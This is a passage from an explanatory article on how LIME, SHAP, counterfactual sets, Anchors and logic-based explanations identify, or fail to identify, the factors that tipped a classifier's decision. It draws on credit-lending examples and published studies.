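Fernández-Loría and colleagues looked for the same effects in real data from Lending Club, a platform where individuals lend to one another. They took 71,938 three-year loans at 13% interest and trained a logistic regression on 70% of them to predict default from twelve factors. A simulated lender denied credit to anyone with an estimated default risk above 23%. They "removed" a factor by setting it to its average value. They avoided the first problem by using SHAP to explain the decisions rather than the scores.

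Two of the rejected applications, Loan 1 and Loan 4, had the same most important factors, with the loan amount at the top. Loan 1 had 6 counterfactual sets and Loan 4 had 15. They shared only one, a smaller loan, although a reader of the two lists of factors would expect the same changes to help both applicants. An average income would also have been enough by itself for Loan 4, but it helped Loan 1 only together with another change, such as a longer credit history.

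The counts of 6 and 15 exaggerate the difference between the loans. The data record each borrower's FICO credit score as a range, and the study treats the top and bottom of the range as separate factors. Eleven of Loan 4's 15 sets combine one end of the range with another factor. If the two ends counted as one factor, Loan 1 would have five sets and Loan 4 would have four. The two loans would still share only one set, so the main finding does not change.

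The researchers supposed that the applicant for Loan 4 could change only the loan amount and the income. SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5, and either change was enough to get the loan. Then they made the lender stricter by lowering the threshold 2.5 percentage points. The applicant now needed both a smaller loan and a higher income, but the weights stayed the same. An applicant who relied on them might work to raise only their income and be refused again.

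This conclusion applies even more directly to LIME. A new threshold doesn't change the scores, so LIME's usual list can change only through random variation in the copies. If someone gave LIME the decisions instead of the scores, its weights would probably change with the threshold, but they still wouldn't show whether the applicant had to make one change or two. The exact figure of 0.5 is specific to SHAP.

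The same study shows that the explanation depends heavily on what the applicant is compared with. Instead of using overall averages, the researchers predicted a typical value for each factor from the applicant's other details, using only applicants the system would approve. This comes close to the comparison with similar successful customers that Poyiadzi and colleagues describe. The loan amount then disappeared from the explanations, and the only explanation for both Loan 1 and Loan 4 was an income about $33,000 lower than expected.

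Fernández-Loría and colleagues take this to mean that similar applicants ask for similar amounts. A simpler explanation is that the monthly installment, one of the details used for the prediction, almost determines the amount, because every loan in the sample had the same interest rate and length. The income result doesn't have this flaw, but it shows that a factor can stop being a tipping factor when only the baseline changes.

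Another of their case studies has a real counterpart to the third classifier. A veterans' charity was deciding which households to ask for donations by mail. For each household, the simulated system multiplied the estimated chance of a donation by its estimated size, then chose the top 5%. For one chosen household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP value in the model that predicted donation size, yet this factor was in all six of the household's counterfactual sets.

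### How often do lists miss the decisive factors?

These cases show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured something close to its frequency on three public credit datasets. They trained several classifiers and, for each person denied credit, checked whether any change to a single factor would have led to approval. They then made lists of the four factors with the largest LIME or SHAP weights and counted the lists that included at least one factor that could have changed the decision on its own.

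The test isn't quite the same as the margin test. It allows a factor to take any feasible value, not only a baseline value, and it excludes factors that people can't change, such as age. A list that correctly named age as the tipping factor would therefore count as a failure. To separate the two effects, the researchers also made lists from changeable factors only. All figures are percentages of the people denied credit:

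| Dataset and classifier | One factor could reverse the decision | LIME names such a factor | SHAP names such a factor | LIME, changeable factors only | SHAP, changeable factors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity, logistic regression | 41.0 | 7.3 | 22.7 | 23.2 | 29.7 |
| FICO home-equity, boosted trees | 25.3 | 6.8 | 17.7 | 20.0 | 20.4 |
| German credit, logistic regression | 74.2 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 40.6 | 34.9 |
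| German credit, boosted trees | 68.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 29.5 | 32.7 |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4 | 34.5 | 53.2 | 44.0 | 66.9 |
| Give Me Some Credit, boosted trees | 76.0 | 58.2 | 56.7 | 68.4 | 69.4 |

Much of the failure in the middle columns comes from listing factors that nobody can change. The last two columns are the fairer test of whether weights find the decisive factors. Their results vary a lot. On the third dataset with boosted trees, the lists caught about nine in ten of the cases where one factor could have reversed the decision. On the German data with the same classifier type, they caught fewer than half, even though only nine factors were changeable and the list had room for four.

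Mothilal and Tan changed only the first-, second- or third-ranked factor in 200 cases from each of three datasets. On the German credit data, altering any one of these factors changed the decision at most 50% of the time, and often less than 30%. Altering the other 17 factors together changed it almost every time, but this compares one factor with 17, and most of the decisions were presumably not close. Higher-ranked factors were generally more likely to change the decision, with some exceptions. In hospital data with more than 200 factors, for example, LIME's third-ranked factor changed the decision more often than its first.

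A study of models that predict how freight will travel gives a sense of scale. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), the researchers deleted five factors at a time and recorded the effect on the models' predictions, averaged over six models:

| Factors deleted | Average change in probability (points) | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP's top five | 18.3 | 22.5% |
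| LIME's top five | 16.3 | 17.8% |
| Five at random | 4.7 | 5.2% |

Both methods found factors that mattered to the score. But about four in five predictions stayed the same when all five factors were removed, because the margin was too large. For those predictions, a list of main factors describes why the score is high or low, and no single factor on it decided the classification.

### LIME's surrogate can miss the nearest boundary

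The loan example assumes that the weights are exact. In practice, a lender using LIME gets them from a surrogate, and in a close decision the surrogate needs to be accurate where the classification changes. All the points where it changes make up the decision boundary. For the lender, these are all the possible applicants with a score of exactly 20%.

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) tested whether LIME's surrogate matches the nearest part of the classifier's boundary in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*. They trained a random forest on an artificial dataset with two factors, in which the two classes form interlocking crescents separated by a curved boundary. They then had LIME explain three points in different places. A linear surrogate's boundary is the straight line where its score is 0.5, so they could draw it on the same picture as the forest's boundary.

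The forest's boundary ran in different directions near the three points, but LIME's three lines had similar slopes. Near one point, the forest's boundary sloped downward while LIME's line sloped upward. Each line followed the overall division between the crescents better than it followed the boundary nearest the point. Laugel and colleagues attribute this to LIME taking its copies from the whole dataset. A factor that separates the classes across most of the data can then hide one that matters only near the case. *FAT Forensics* has a similar picture for crescents. An almost vertical straight line would fit the nearby boundary well, but the distribution of the data tilts the LIME-style surrogate.

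The slope of the boundary near an applicant determines which changes would help them. If the boundary there depends mostly on card use, but across all applicants it depends mostly on debt, LIME may list debt first even though a small change in card use would have been enough to reverse the decision.

Laugel and colleagues tried narrowing the kernel, choosing the best width for each dataset, but this helped only a little on most of them. The experiments in *s-LIME* (2022) confirm that a very small width can produce unfaithful or even empty explanations. A more basic difficulty is that if the case is some distance from the boundary, the closest copies will all get the same classification, so they can't show where it changes.

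Laugel and colleagues therefore moved the center of the sample. Their method works as follows:

1. Generate points in a small sphere around the case and get the classifier's answer for each.
2. Enlarge the sphere until one of the points gets the other classification. This point lies just across the nearest boundary.
3. Draw new points evenly from a sphere around that boundary point.
4. Fit the surrogate to the classifier's answers for these new points.

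To compare the methods, they checked how well each surrogate separated the classifier's two classes in a small sphere around the original case. On this scale 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork:

| Dataset | LIME | LIME with a narrower kernel | Sampling around the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit-card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
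| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The credit result is the most relevant here, and LIME's 0.67 is not much better than guessing. The test favors a surrogate built for the boundary because it scores only the classifications, not the probabilities that LIME is designed to approximate. But the classifications are what matter to someone who wants to know what tipped a decision.

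White and d'Avila Garcez gave LIME's surrogate a more demanding test, which was to estimate how far one factor would have to move to change the classification. They found the true distance by moving each factor step by step until the classification changed, then calculated the distance implied by LIME's formula. They turned off LIME's bins, used 15,000 copies and tried several kernel widths. Even so, LIME's estimate was within their tolerance in only 12% of cases on credit-card data, and in 14–30% on four other datasets.

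In the credit-card example, LIME's surrogate gave the right classification for over 94% of the cases, with an average R² of about 0.7, but its estimate of the probability was off by 8 percentage points. When a decision has a margin of only 0.4 points, an error that large hides the factors that tipped it. White and d'Avila Garcez anticipate the objection that LIME wasn't designed for this test, and reply that a satisfactory explanation has to cover what would have changed the outcome. The objection is a fair defense of LIME's inventors, but it doesn't help a lender who uses the list to tell people why they narrowly missed a loan.

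Their own method, CLEAR, picks copies that range from the case to just beyond the boundary, with equal numbers in each range of scores. It also forces the surrogate to match the classifier's score for the case itself and allows curves and interactions. This raised the success rate to 39% on the credit-card data and 54–80% on the other datasets. Adding the exact boundary points to the sample raised it further, to 55% and 77–99.8%, though the surrogate was then tested on points already in its sample.

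Later work supports the idea of sampling near the boundary. In *ExpProof* (2025), a version of LIME that does so was consistently more faithful to neural networks than the standard version, with both 300 and 5,000 copies. In *ABLE* (2025), Khadka, Lei and colleagues start from 150 points close to the case, push each one just across the boundary and then just back again, and fit the surrogate to the resulting pairs. Over 18 combinations of dataset and neural network, ABLE's average R² was 0.83–0.91, depending on how they found the pairs, while LIME's was 0.50. However, they tested each method on points from its own neighborhood, and ABLE's was very small, which made a good fit easier to achieve. Three of the four versions of ABLE also need access to the network's internals, which LIME doesn't.

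Poyiadzi and colleagues, who include Laugel and Renard, point out that sampling around the boundary leaves open how large the sphere around the boundary point should be. One boundary point may also be too few, because the boundary can lie close to a case in several directions. An applicant might be able to get the loan either by paying off some debt or by using less of their card limit, but the nearest boundary point reflects only one combination of changes.

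A better surrogate would not put the inquiry on the declined applicant's top-three list either. That lender's classifier adds up its factors, so a surrogate fitted at the 20% threshold would show the same effects as one fitted anywhere else.

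## Which explanations do identify the factors that tipped a decision?

To find out what tipped a decision, someone has to change the applicant's details, check the decision rather than the score, and discard the changes that made no difference. Fernández-Loría and colleagues do this by looking for counterfactual sets, which are sets of factors that change the decision when all of them are set to their baseline values, but not when only some are. The second condition excludes unnecessary factors. With the lender's threshold at 20%, removing high debt and short credit history together would get our applicant the loan, but so would removing either one, so the pair isn't a counterfactual set.

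### Searching for the sets

Five factors can form only 31 sets, and a computer could try them all. Fifty factors can form more than a quadrillion. Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore use a best-first search, which keeps a queue of sets sorted by the score that the applicant would have without those factors. At each step it takes the set with the lowest estimated risk:

- If the lender would still decline, the search adds each remaining factor in turn and puts the larger sets in the queue. It skips any that contain a counterfactual set it has already found.
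- If the lender would approve, the search checks whether a smaller part of the set would have been enough, and records the smallest part that is.

It stops when the queue is empty or, by default, after 30 steps. With the threshold at 12%, the search goes like this:

| Step | Factors removed | Estimated risk (%) | Decision | What the search does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 20.4 | Decline | Queues the five single factors |
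| 2 | Debt | 20.4 − 6.0 = 14.4 | Decline | Queues debt with each other factor |
| 3 | Debt, history | 20.4 − 6.0 − 3.0 = 11.4 | Approve | Records the set, since debt alone leaves 14.4 and history alone 17.4 |
| 4 | Debt, card use | 20.4 − 6.0 − 2.0 = 12.4 | Decline | Queues this pair with the inquiry and with job tenure |
| 5 | Debt, card use, inquiry | 20.4 − 6.0 − 2.0 − 0.6 = 11.8 | Approve | Records the set, since its three pairs leave 12.4, 13.8 and 17.8 |

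After five steps, the search has scored only 13 versions of the applicant and found {debt, history} and {debt, card use, inquiry}. There are no other such sets. The applicant needs to lose more than 8.4 points, but can lose at most 5.6 without changing the debt.

At the original 20% threshold, the same search returns four sets of one factor each: debt, history, card use and the inquiry. This is the first explanation in the loan example to include the inquiry.

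The user can also attach a cost to changing each factor, so the search first looks for the largest drop in score per unit of cost. If the lender gives credit history an infinite cost, because nobody can lengthen it by next month, the search at 12% first finds the set with card use and the inquiry. The costs can also be artificial. In another case study, Fernández-Loría and colleagues simulated a firm that used Facebook Likes to target an advertisement at people over 50. They gave obscure pages a high cost because a reader may not recognize them. For one user, the first explanation then changed from two little-known pages to four popular ones, including Pink Floyd and American Idol.

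The approach works best for decisions that require evidence against someone, such as a refusal or a fraud alert. An ordinary approval usually happens because there wasn't enough evidence to refuse. Some approvals do have a specific reason, such as when a bank lets a foreign card payment through because the customer had reported a trip abroad.

### The nearest alternative case

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed telling people how their case would have had to differ to get a different decision. In one of their examples, a lender tells an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and would have offered it at £45,000. They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time.

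Their method looks for the most similar case that gets a chosen score:

arg min over x′, max over λ, of [ λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

Here x is the applicant, x′ an altered version, f the classifier, y′ the target score and d the distance between x and x′. λ sets the penalty for missing the target. The computer finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats the search until the score is close enough to the target. The search can stop at an x′ that is closer to x than similar alternatives but not the closest overall, so the researchers run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

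The answer depends heavily on the distance. Wachter and colleagues recommend

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of factor k, meaning the median distance of people in the data from the median person. A change therefore counts for less if people differ widely on that factor.

Suppose our applicant's debt ratio is 60% and the baseline is 30%, so each percentage point adds 0.2 points of risk. Their card use is 40 percentage points above its baseline, and each of those adds 0.05 points. The median absolute deviations are 10 for debt and 20 for card use. To get under the 20% threshold by changing only one factor, the applicant needs either 2 percentage points less debt, a distance of 0.2, or 8 less card use, a distance of 0.4. The nearest alternative is therefore the same applicant with a debt ratio just under 58%. When effects are linear, as here, minimizing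 this distance always changes only the factor with the largest effect per unit of distance. Minimizing squared distances would instead change both factors, lowering each by about 1.6 percentage points.

At the 12% threshold, the nearest alternative is a debt ratio just under 18%, with nothing else changed. The search for counterfactual sets cannot find this alternative because it moves the debt ratio only as far as its baseline of 30%.

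Wachter and colleagues tried several distance measures on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score. They looked for the changes that would have given each student an average prediction. With unscaled squared distances, the answers included a race of 0.3, on a scale where 0 meant white and 1 meant black. When they allowed only 0 or 1, one student needed an earlier grade average of −1.6 and another needed 8.4. The recommended distance gave sensible answers, such as "If your LSAT was 34.0". For both black students in the table, the nearest alternative also changed their race to white, which shows that the network used race. An alternative that left race unchanged would not have shown that the network ignored it, since each alternative describes only one way of changing the result.

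### Rules and sufficient reasons

Anchors, a method developed by LIME's inventors, looks for facts that were enough to produce a decision, rather than changes that would have altered it. It returns an if-then rule, such as "if debt is high and credit history is short, decline". In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro and colleagues define a rule's precision as the share of altered cases satisfying it that keep the original classification. Coverage is the share of cases to which the rule applies. The user chooses a target precision, and Anchors looks for the rule with the widest coverage that very probably meets that target (*MAnchors*, 2025). According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default software looks for the shortest rule instead, because calculating coverage takes a lot of computation and shorter rules tend to cover more cases.

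An anchor can leave out the inquiry, as LIME does. Suppose each factor outside the rule is present in half of the altered applicants. At the 20% threshold, the rule "high debt, short history, high card use" has a precision of 75%, since it fails only for applicants with long job tenure and no inquiry. If the target is 70%, this is the shortest acceptable rule, and it contains the same three factors as the LIME list. With a target of 90%, the rule has to include the inquiry.

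Logic-based methods accept no exceptions. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, describe a minimal sufficient reason as a set of factors that guarantees the classification whatever values the others take, and that stops doing so if any factor is dropped. In their terms it answers "why?", while a contrastive explanation, a smallest set of factors whose change can alter the classification, answers "why not?" If every factor has only two possible values, contrastive explanations are the same as counterfactual sets. For our applicant, with each factor either as it is or at its baseline, the two kinds are:

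| Threshold | Counterfactual sets | Minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | {debt}, {history}, {card use}, {inquiry} | {debt, history, card use, inquiry} |
| 12% | {debt, history}, {debt, card use, inquiry} | {debt}, {history, card use}, {history, inquiry} |

Each sufficient reason is a minimal set of factors that includes at least one from every counterfactual set, and each counterfactual set is a minimal set that includes at least one from every sufficient reason. A complete list of either kind is therefore enough to work out the other. In the close decision, the counterfactual sets are short and the sufficient reason is long, so an applicant who narrowly missed a loan will probably find the counterfactual sets more useful. When the decision is less close, high debt alone is a sufficient reason.

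Even a complete list of counterfactual sets and sufficient reasons doesn't always reveal the classifier's rule. Suppose a case has both A and B. A rule that requires both factors and a rule that requires both or neither have the same counterfactual sets, {A} and {B}, and the same sufficient reason, {A, B}. The rules give different results only when both factors change, which neither kind of explanation covers.

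At the 20% threshold, the applicant could get any of these answers:

| Explanation | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| LIME or SHAP weights | What moved the score most? | High debt |
| Counterfactual sets | Which facts, at their baseline values, would have changed the decision? | Debt, history, card use or the inquiry, any one of them |
| Nearest alternative | What is the smallest change that would have been enough? | A debt ratio just under 58% |
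| Anchor with a 70% target | Which facts usually lead to this decision? | Debt, history and card use |
| Minimal sufficient reason | Which facts guarantee this decision? | Debt, history, card use and the inquiry |

### Do Shapley values misrank the factors?

Marques-Silva and Huang call a factor relevant if it appears in at least one minimal sufficient reason, and argue that Shapley values can rank irrelevant factors above relevant ones. In their example, a small decision tree with four yes/no factors outputs yes only if the first factor is absent and exactly one of the other three is present. The case being explained has none of the four, so the output is no. Adding any one of the last three would change it to yes, while the first factor appears in no minimal sufficient reason and no contrastive explanation. Yet the first factor has the largest Shapley value, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for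 each of the others.

To see how common this is, they checked every possible classifier with four yes/no factors, except the two that always give the same answer. In 61.7% of the 65,534 classifiers, an irrelevant factor outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible cases, and in 1.9% an irrelevant factor came first for at least one case. By their totals, the rates across individual cases were about 10% and 0.2%. Most of these classifiers are unlike anything a lender would train. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the misranking can happen with any number of yes/no factors, but not how often it does.

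Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" for explaining classifiers. This seems too strong, because they define "irrelevant" narrowly, as belonging to no sufficient reason for the classification. Our applicant's long job tenure is irrelevant to the refusal by that definition, but it lowered the estimated risk by 1.2 points, twice as much as the inquiry raised it, and the applicant might well want to know that it counted in their favor. The argument does show that nobody should use Shapley values to decide which factors were responsible for a classification.

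*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the problem to the quantity that SHAP averages, not to Shapley's formula. Its remedy is to replace the average score for a set of factors with a 1 if the set is sufficient for the decision and a 0 if it isn't. A factor then gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. For our applicant, the corrected values are:

| Threshold | Debt | History | Card use | Inquiry | Job tenure |
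|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 12% | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

Unlike the usual weights, these values change with the threshold, and at 20% the inquiry counts as much as the debt. But they can't show how the factors combine. If the lender declined anyone with even one of the four factors, each value would also be 0.25, but this applicant would have to change all four factors to get the loan.

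*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* compares the corrected values with SHAP's on eleven datasets and reports "essentially no correlation" between the rankings, but its results are more mixed. On a scale where 1 means the same top factors in the same order, the average agreement was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises, 0.37 for a model of people's incomes and zero for images of digits. The software tested whether a set of factors was sufficient only against a sample of cases. A set passed if no case in the sample contradicted it, which is more likely when few cases share the same values.

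### Measuring necessity and sufficiency

Few single factors guarantee a decision (sufficiency) or are indispensable to it (necessity), so some researchers measure both properties by degree. Mothilal, Mahajan, Tan and Sharma measure a factor's necessity by how often changing it alone changes the classification. To measure its sufficiency, they hold the factor fixed, let everything else vary and record how much harder it becomes to find a case with a different classification.

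The top LIME and SHAP factors often had low necessity, as the last section described, and their sufficiency was even lower. On the income and German credit datasets it was close to zero, since a program could nearly always change the classification without changing the factor. Even the loan grade in the Lending Club data, which dominated both methods' lists, mostly scored below 20%. But this is a harsh test. With 20 factors, keeping the top-ranked one fixed has to preserve the classification under any combination of changes to the other 19, and few useful classifiers let one factor determine the result.

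Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, use two conditional probabilities:

- **Sufficiency:** the probability of the decision, given the factors.
- **Necessity:** the probability of the factors, given the decision.

With the threshold at 12%, the lender declines 25 of the 32 versions of our applicant, including all 16 with high debt. If all versions are equally likely, high debt has a sufficiency of 100% and a necessity of 16/25, or 64%. But removing the debt from the actual applicant leaves the estimate at 14.4%, so the lender still declines. Its necessity for this applicant is therefore zero in the sense that Mothilal and colleagues use. A reported necessity score is ambiguous unless the report specifies which kind it is.

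Watson and colleagues' program, LENS, tries every set of factors and returns the smallest sets that reach a chosen level of sufficiency. In German credit and spam data, its best sets of one to nine factors were more sufficient than the same number of top SHAP factors. LENS had an advantage because it picks its sets by the same measure that the test used. Watson and colleagues also ran Anchors on 100 credit cases with a precision target of 90%, and it missed the target in 14. That miss rate is only slightly above the 10% chance that Anchors allows by default.

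More recent papers report similar findings. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reports that many common methods fail to reliably identify either sufficient or necessary factors. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) found that, in models for assessing oil and gas prospects, the factors LIME or SHAP ranked higher were sometimes no more necessary or sufficient than those ranked lower.

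### Too many answers, and impossible ones

A decision usually has several counterfactual sets. With 20 factors, there can be as many as 184,756, if changing any ten of them, but no fewer, reverses the decision. Critics see this as a disadvantage compared with a single list of weights. Fernández-Loría and colleagues reply that a simpler explanation isn't better if it doesn't explain the decision, and that a lender can rank the sets by cost and show only the first few. That is reasonable, but whoever sets the costs then decides which reasons the applicant sees. The 30-step limit can also end the search before it has found every set.

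Some counterfactual explanations describe a person who could not exist or changes the applicant could not make. For a 23-year-old man in the German credit data, one of the smallest sets of changes LENS found was to be 65 and own a home. Wachter and colleagues treat the factors as independent, partly because realistic causal models are hard to build and explain. They suggest offering several alternatives, since the one requiring the smallest change may not be the most useful.

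The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. In the Facebook study, finding one counterfactual set for each of 500 people took about 15 seconds, while SHAP took roughly 50 times as long per explanation. LENS has to try every set, so Watson and colleagues reduced each e-mail to about ten components, such as the sender and the subject line. MAnchors speeds up Anchors by reusing rules from earlier cases. Fast methods for finding guaranteed sufficient reasons exist for some types of classifier but not for others. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that even deciding whether a factor is relevant is NP-hard for some very simple classifiers, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Computing any weight that is zero only for irrelevant factors, including the corrected Shapley values, must then be NP-hard for those classifiers too.

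The choice of baseline can change the answer completely, as it did in the Lending Club study when income replaced the loan amount as the main reason. For Loan 1, the differences were:

| | Compared with the average applicant | Compared with similar approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | $16,122 higher | $123 higher |
| Annual income | $9,065 lower | $32,568 lower |

In the second comparison, raising the income to the expected level was enough by itself to change the decision for all four loans the researchers examined. The income gaps ranged from about $30,000 to $85,000. For three of the loans, income was the only counterfactual set. Loan 3 had two more, each with three factors, including a high debt-to-income ratio and a short credit history. The comparison can also change whether a value counts as high or low. The applicant for Loan 4 had one more open credit line than average,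 but one fewer than similar approved applicants.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues think an investor deciding whether to fund a loan may want the first comparison, while an applicant who hopes to be approved may want the second. Choosing a comparison can be awkward with text. Watson and colleagues wanted to know which words led a classifier to wrongly rate "read book forget movie" as positive. Deleted words are usually replaced with a placeholder for unknown words, but the classifier rated that as positive too. They used "plate" instead, and found that replacing "read", "forget" or "movie" with it made the rating negative.

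### Using weights and counterfactual sets together

Mothilal and colleagues argue for using both kinds of explanation because they measure different things. LIME and SHAP weights come closer to sufficiency, since they reflect how much a factor raises the chance of the decision across many altered cases. Counterfactuals start from the actual case and measure necessity. A lender that used both could tell our applicant:

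- **What raised your estimated risk most:** high debt (+6.0 points), short credit history (+3.0) and high card use (+2.0).
- **What would have changed the decision:** your estimated risk was 20.4%, and we decline at 20%. We would have approved the loan without the high debt, the short history, the high card use or the recent inquiry. Any one of these changes would have been enough.

If the lender moved its threshold to 12%, the weights would stay the same, but the counterfactual sets would change. The applicant would have to remove the high debt and also either lengthen their credit history or both reduce their card use and have no recent inquiry. The weights are still useful to someone who plans to try a stricter lender, because they show which changes would lower the estimate most. The counterfactual sets show that changing the largest factor is not always enough.

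Weights can also speed up the search for counterfactual sets, because the search can start with higher-ranked factors, which are usually more likely to change a decision.

The weights and the counterfactual sets need the same baseline. The same debt can get a negative SHAP weight in a comparison with declined applicants and a positive one in a comparison with approved applicants. A lender that took its weights from the first comparison and its counterfactual sets from the second could tell an applicant both that their debt helped them and that they would have got the loan without it.

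## Would the same decision get the same list twice?

If the lender runs LIME again on the same applicant and classifier, LIME draws new random copies and the weights shift a little. The list can also change if someone chooses different settings or a different method, or if the applicant's debt ratio moves by a fraction of a point. Drawing more copies reduces the random shifts but not the other changes.

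### New copies, new weights

Suppose that two factors have average weights of 0.030 and 0.027 over many runs, and that in any one run each weight has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.004. The gap between the averages is 0.003, but the error in the gap has a standard deviation of 0.004 × √2, or about 0.0057. If the errors follow a bell curve, the smaller factor comes out ahead in about 30% of runs, compared with 50% if the order were decided by a coin toss. The order in a single run is therefore weak evidence of which factor has the larger average weight. But if only one of the two can take third place on a three-item list, that order decides which one the applicant hears about.

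The noise comes from whatever the surrogate can't fit. With 5,000 copies and four bins per factor, LIME would produce an error of about 0.004 if the surrogate typically missed the classifier's score by 12 percentage points. If a classifier only adds up factors that are either present or absent, a surrogate with all the factors fits every copy, and the weights hardly change between runs.

Stability varies with the data and the classifier. Zhang, Song and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on the same case in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) and counted how often each factor made the list. For one newsgroup message, the words "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" appeared every time. On artificial data with eight factors, different runs picked different factors. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored the stability of LIME's weights for four types of tree-based classifiers on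 three business datasets. The weights were most stable for random forests on all three.

Chugh and colleagues compared LIME's top five factors across repeated runs, dividing the number of shared factors by the number of distinct ones. This score averaged between 0.65 and 0.77 on four tabular datasets. Two lists that share four of their five factors score 0.67, so typically about one factor in the top five changed. They used 500 queries per explanation, a tenth of LIME's default for tabular data. For images, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 pictures and found that the rankings had an agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect.

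SHAP has the same problem when it estimates its values from samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from German credit data in which a neural network confidently rejects an applicant. One run of SHAP ranks the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while another run, with the same network and applicant, ranks savings, checking account and credit history highest. The main difference between the runs is the random set of 100 background cases that supply the baseline values. So part of the change isn't really an error, since each run compares the applicant with a slightly different group of people, though the applicant would have no way of knowing this.

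### Settings

Amoukou and Brunel trained a random forest on the German credit data and computed LIME's weights with two kernel widths, one twice the other. About 20% of the weights changed sign. They don't report how many signs would have changed in a rerun with the same width, so some of these may have been weights near zero that flipped by chance.

The number of factors on the list matters less for tabular data. LIME draws each factor's values separately, so leaving one factor out of the formula hardly affects the weights of the others. However, the software uses one method to select factors for lists of up to six and another for longer lists, so a list of seven could omit a factor that was on the list of six.

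In the earlier example, changing the number of LIME's own bins from four to five reduced the weight of the debt ratio from 3.3 points to zero. Organizations also sort values into bins before the data reach the classifier, for example by recording an age group instead of an age. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) tested how much this affects LIME and SHAP. Patel trained a random forest to predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and then kept it fixed. In each of six conditions, the forest received the midpoint of a person's age bin instead of their exact age, with three, five or ten bins that either were equally wide or held equal numbers of people. Patel turned off LIME's own bins so that they wouldn't interfere.

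Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people in every condition, repeating SHAP three times and LIME five times. To allow for noise, Patel divided the change in the weight of age after binning by the change from rerunning the same method on the original ages. A ratio above 1 means that binning changed the weight more than a rerun did.

| Age bins | SHAP: change relative to a rerun | LIME: change relative to a rerun |
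|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.2 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 |

SHAP's change exceeded the noise in all six conditions, and LIME's in only two, both with three bins. LIME's weights for age were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than SHAP's, so noise could more easily hide the effect of binning, and the lower count doesn't make LIME more reliable. The ratios also understate LIME's response somewhat, because Patel used the same random copies for the original and the binned ages but new copies for the reruns. A ratio below 1 therefore means that someone comparing two ordinary LIME runs couldn't have detected an effect, though there may still have been one.

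SHAP's larger response isn't necessarily a fault either. With three bins holding equal numbers of people, everyone aged 44 to 90 becomes 67, so the forest receives different information about a 45-year-old. SHAP's weights must add up to the difference between the score and the baseline, so any change in that difference appears in the weights. In LIME, the formula's constant can absorb the change.

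The forest changed its classification for at most 5.8% of the people. The three top factors typically stayed the same with both methods, but a reader who compared the sizes of the weights could have reached a different view of how much age mattered. The study covers one dataset, one factor and one classifier, so the ratios may not carry over to lending. Measuring the noise first is a good idea anywhere and takes only a few extra runs.

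### A slightly different applicant

Khadka and colleagues also expect a stable explanation to withstand minor noise in the case itself. With LIME's default bins, an explanation can fail this test when a value is near the edge of a bin. In the earlier example, debt ratios range evenly from 0 to 100% and each percentage point adds 0.2 points of risk. An applicant with a ratio of 49.9% is in the second of four bins, where the average ratio is 37.5%. The other three bins average 54.2%, so the weight is 0.2 × (37.5 − 54.2), or −3.3 points. An applicant with a ratio of 50.1% is in the third bin and gets +3.3 points. Their scores differ by only 0.04 points, but debt counts in the first applicant's favor and against the second.

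Sometimes the list should change between two similar people, because the classifier itself responds to them very differently. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit-risk model out of five smaller ones and found that altering its inputs by about 1% moved the estimated risk by 7.8 points on average. They also report that similar applicants got materially different explanations. If the model is that sensitive, giving all of them the same list would hide the sensitivity, which the lender should know about.

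### Two methods, two lists

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such explanations at work, and 21 said they had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and kernel SHAP. They ran the sampling methods until the results settled, or with far more copies than usual, so random noise can't be the main reason for the disagreement they found.

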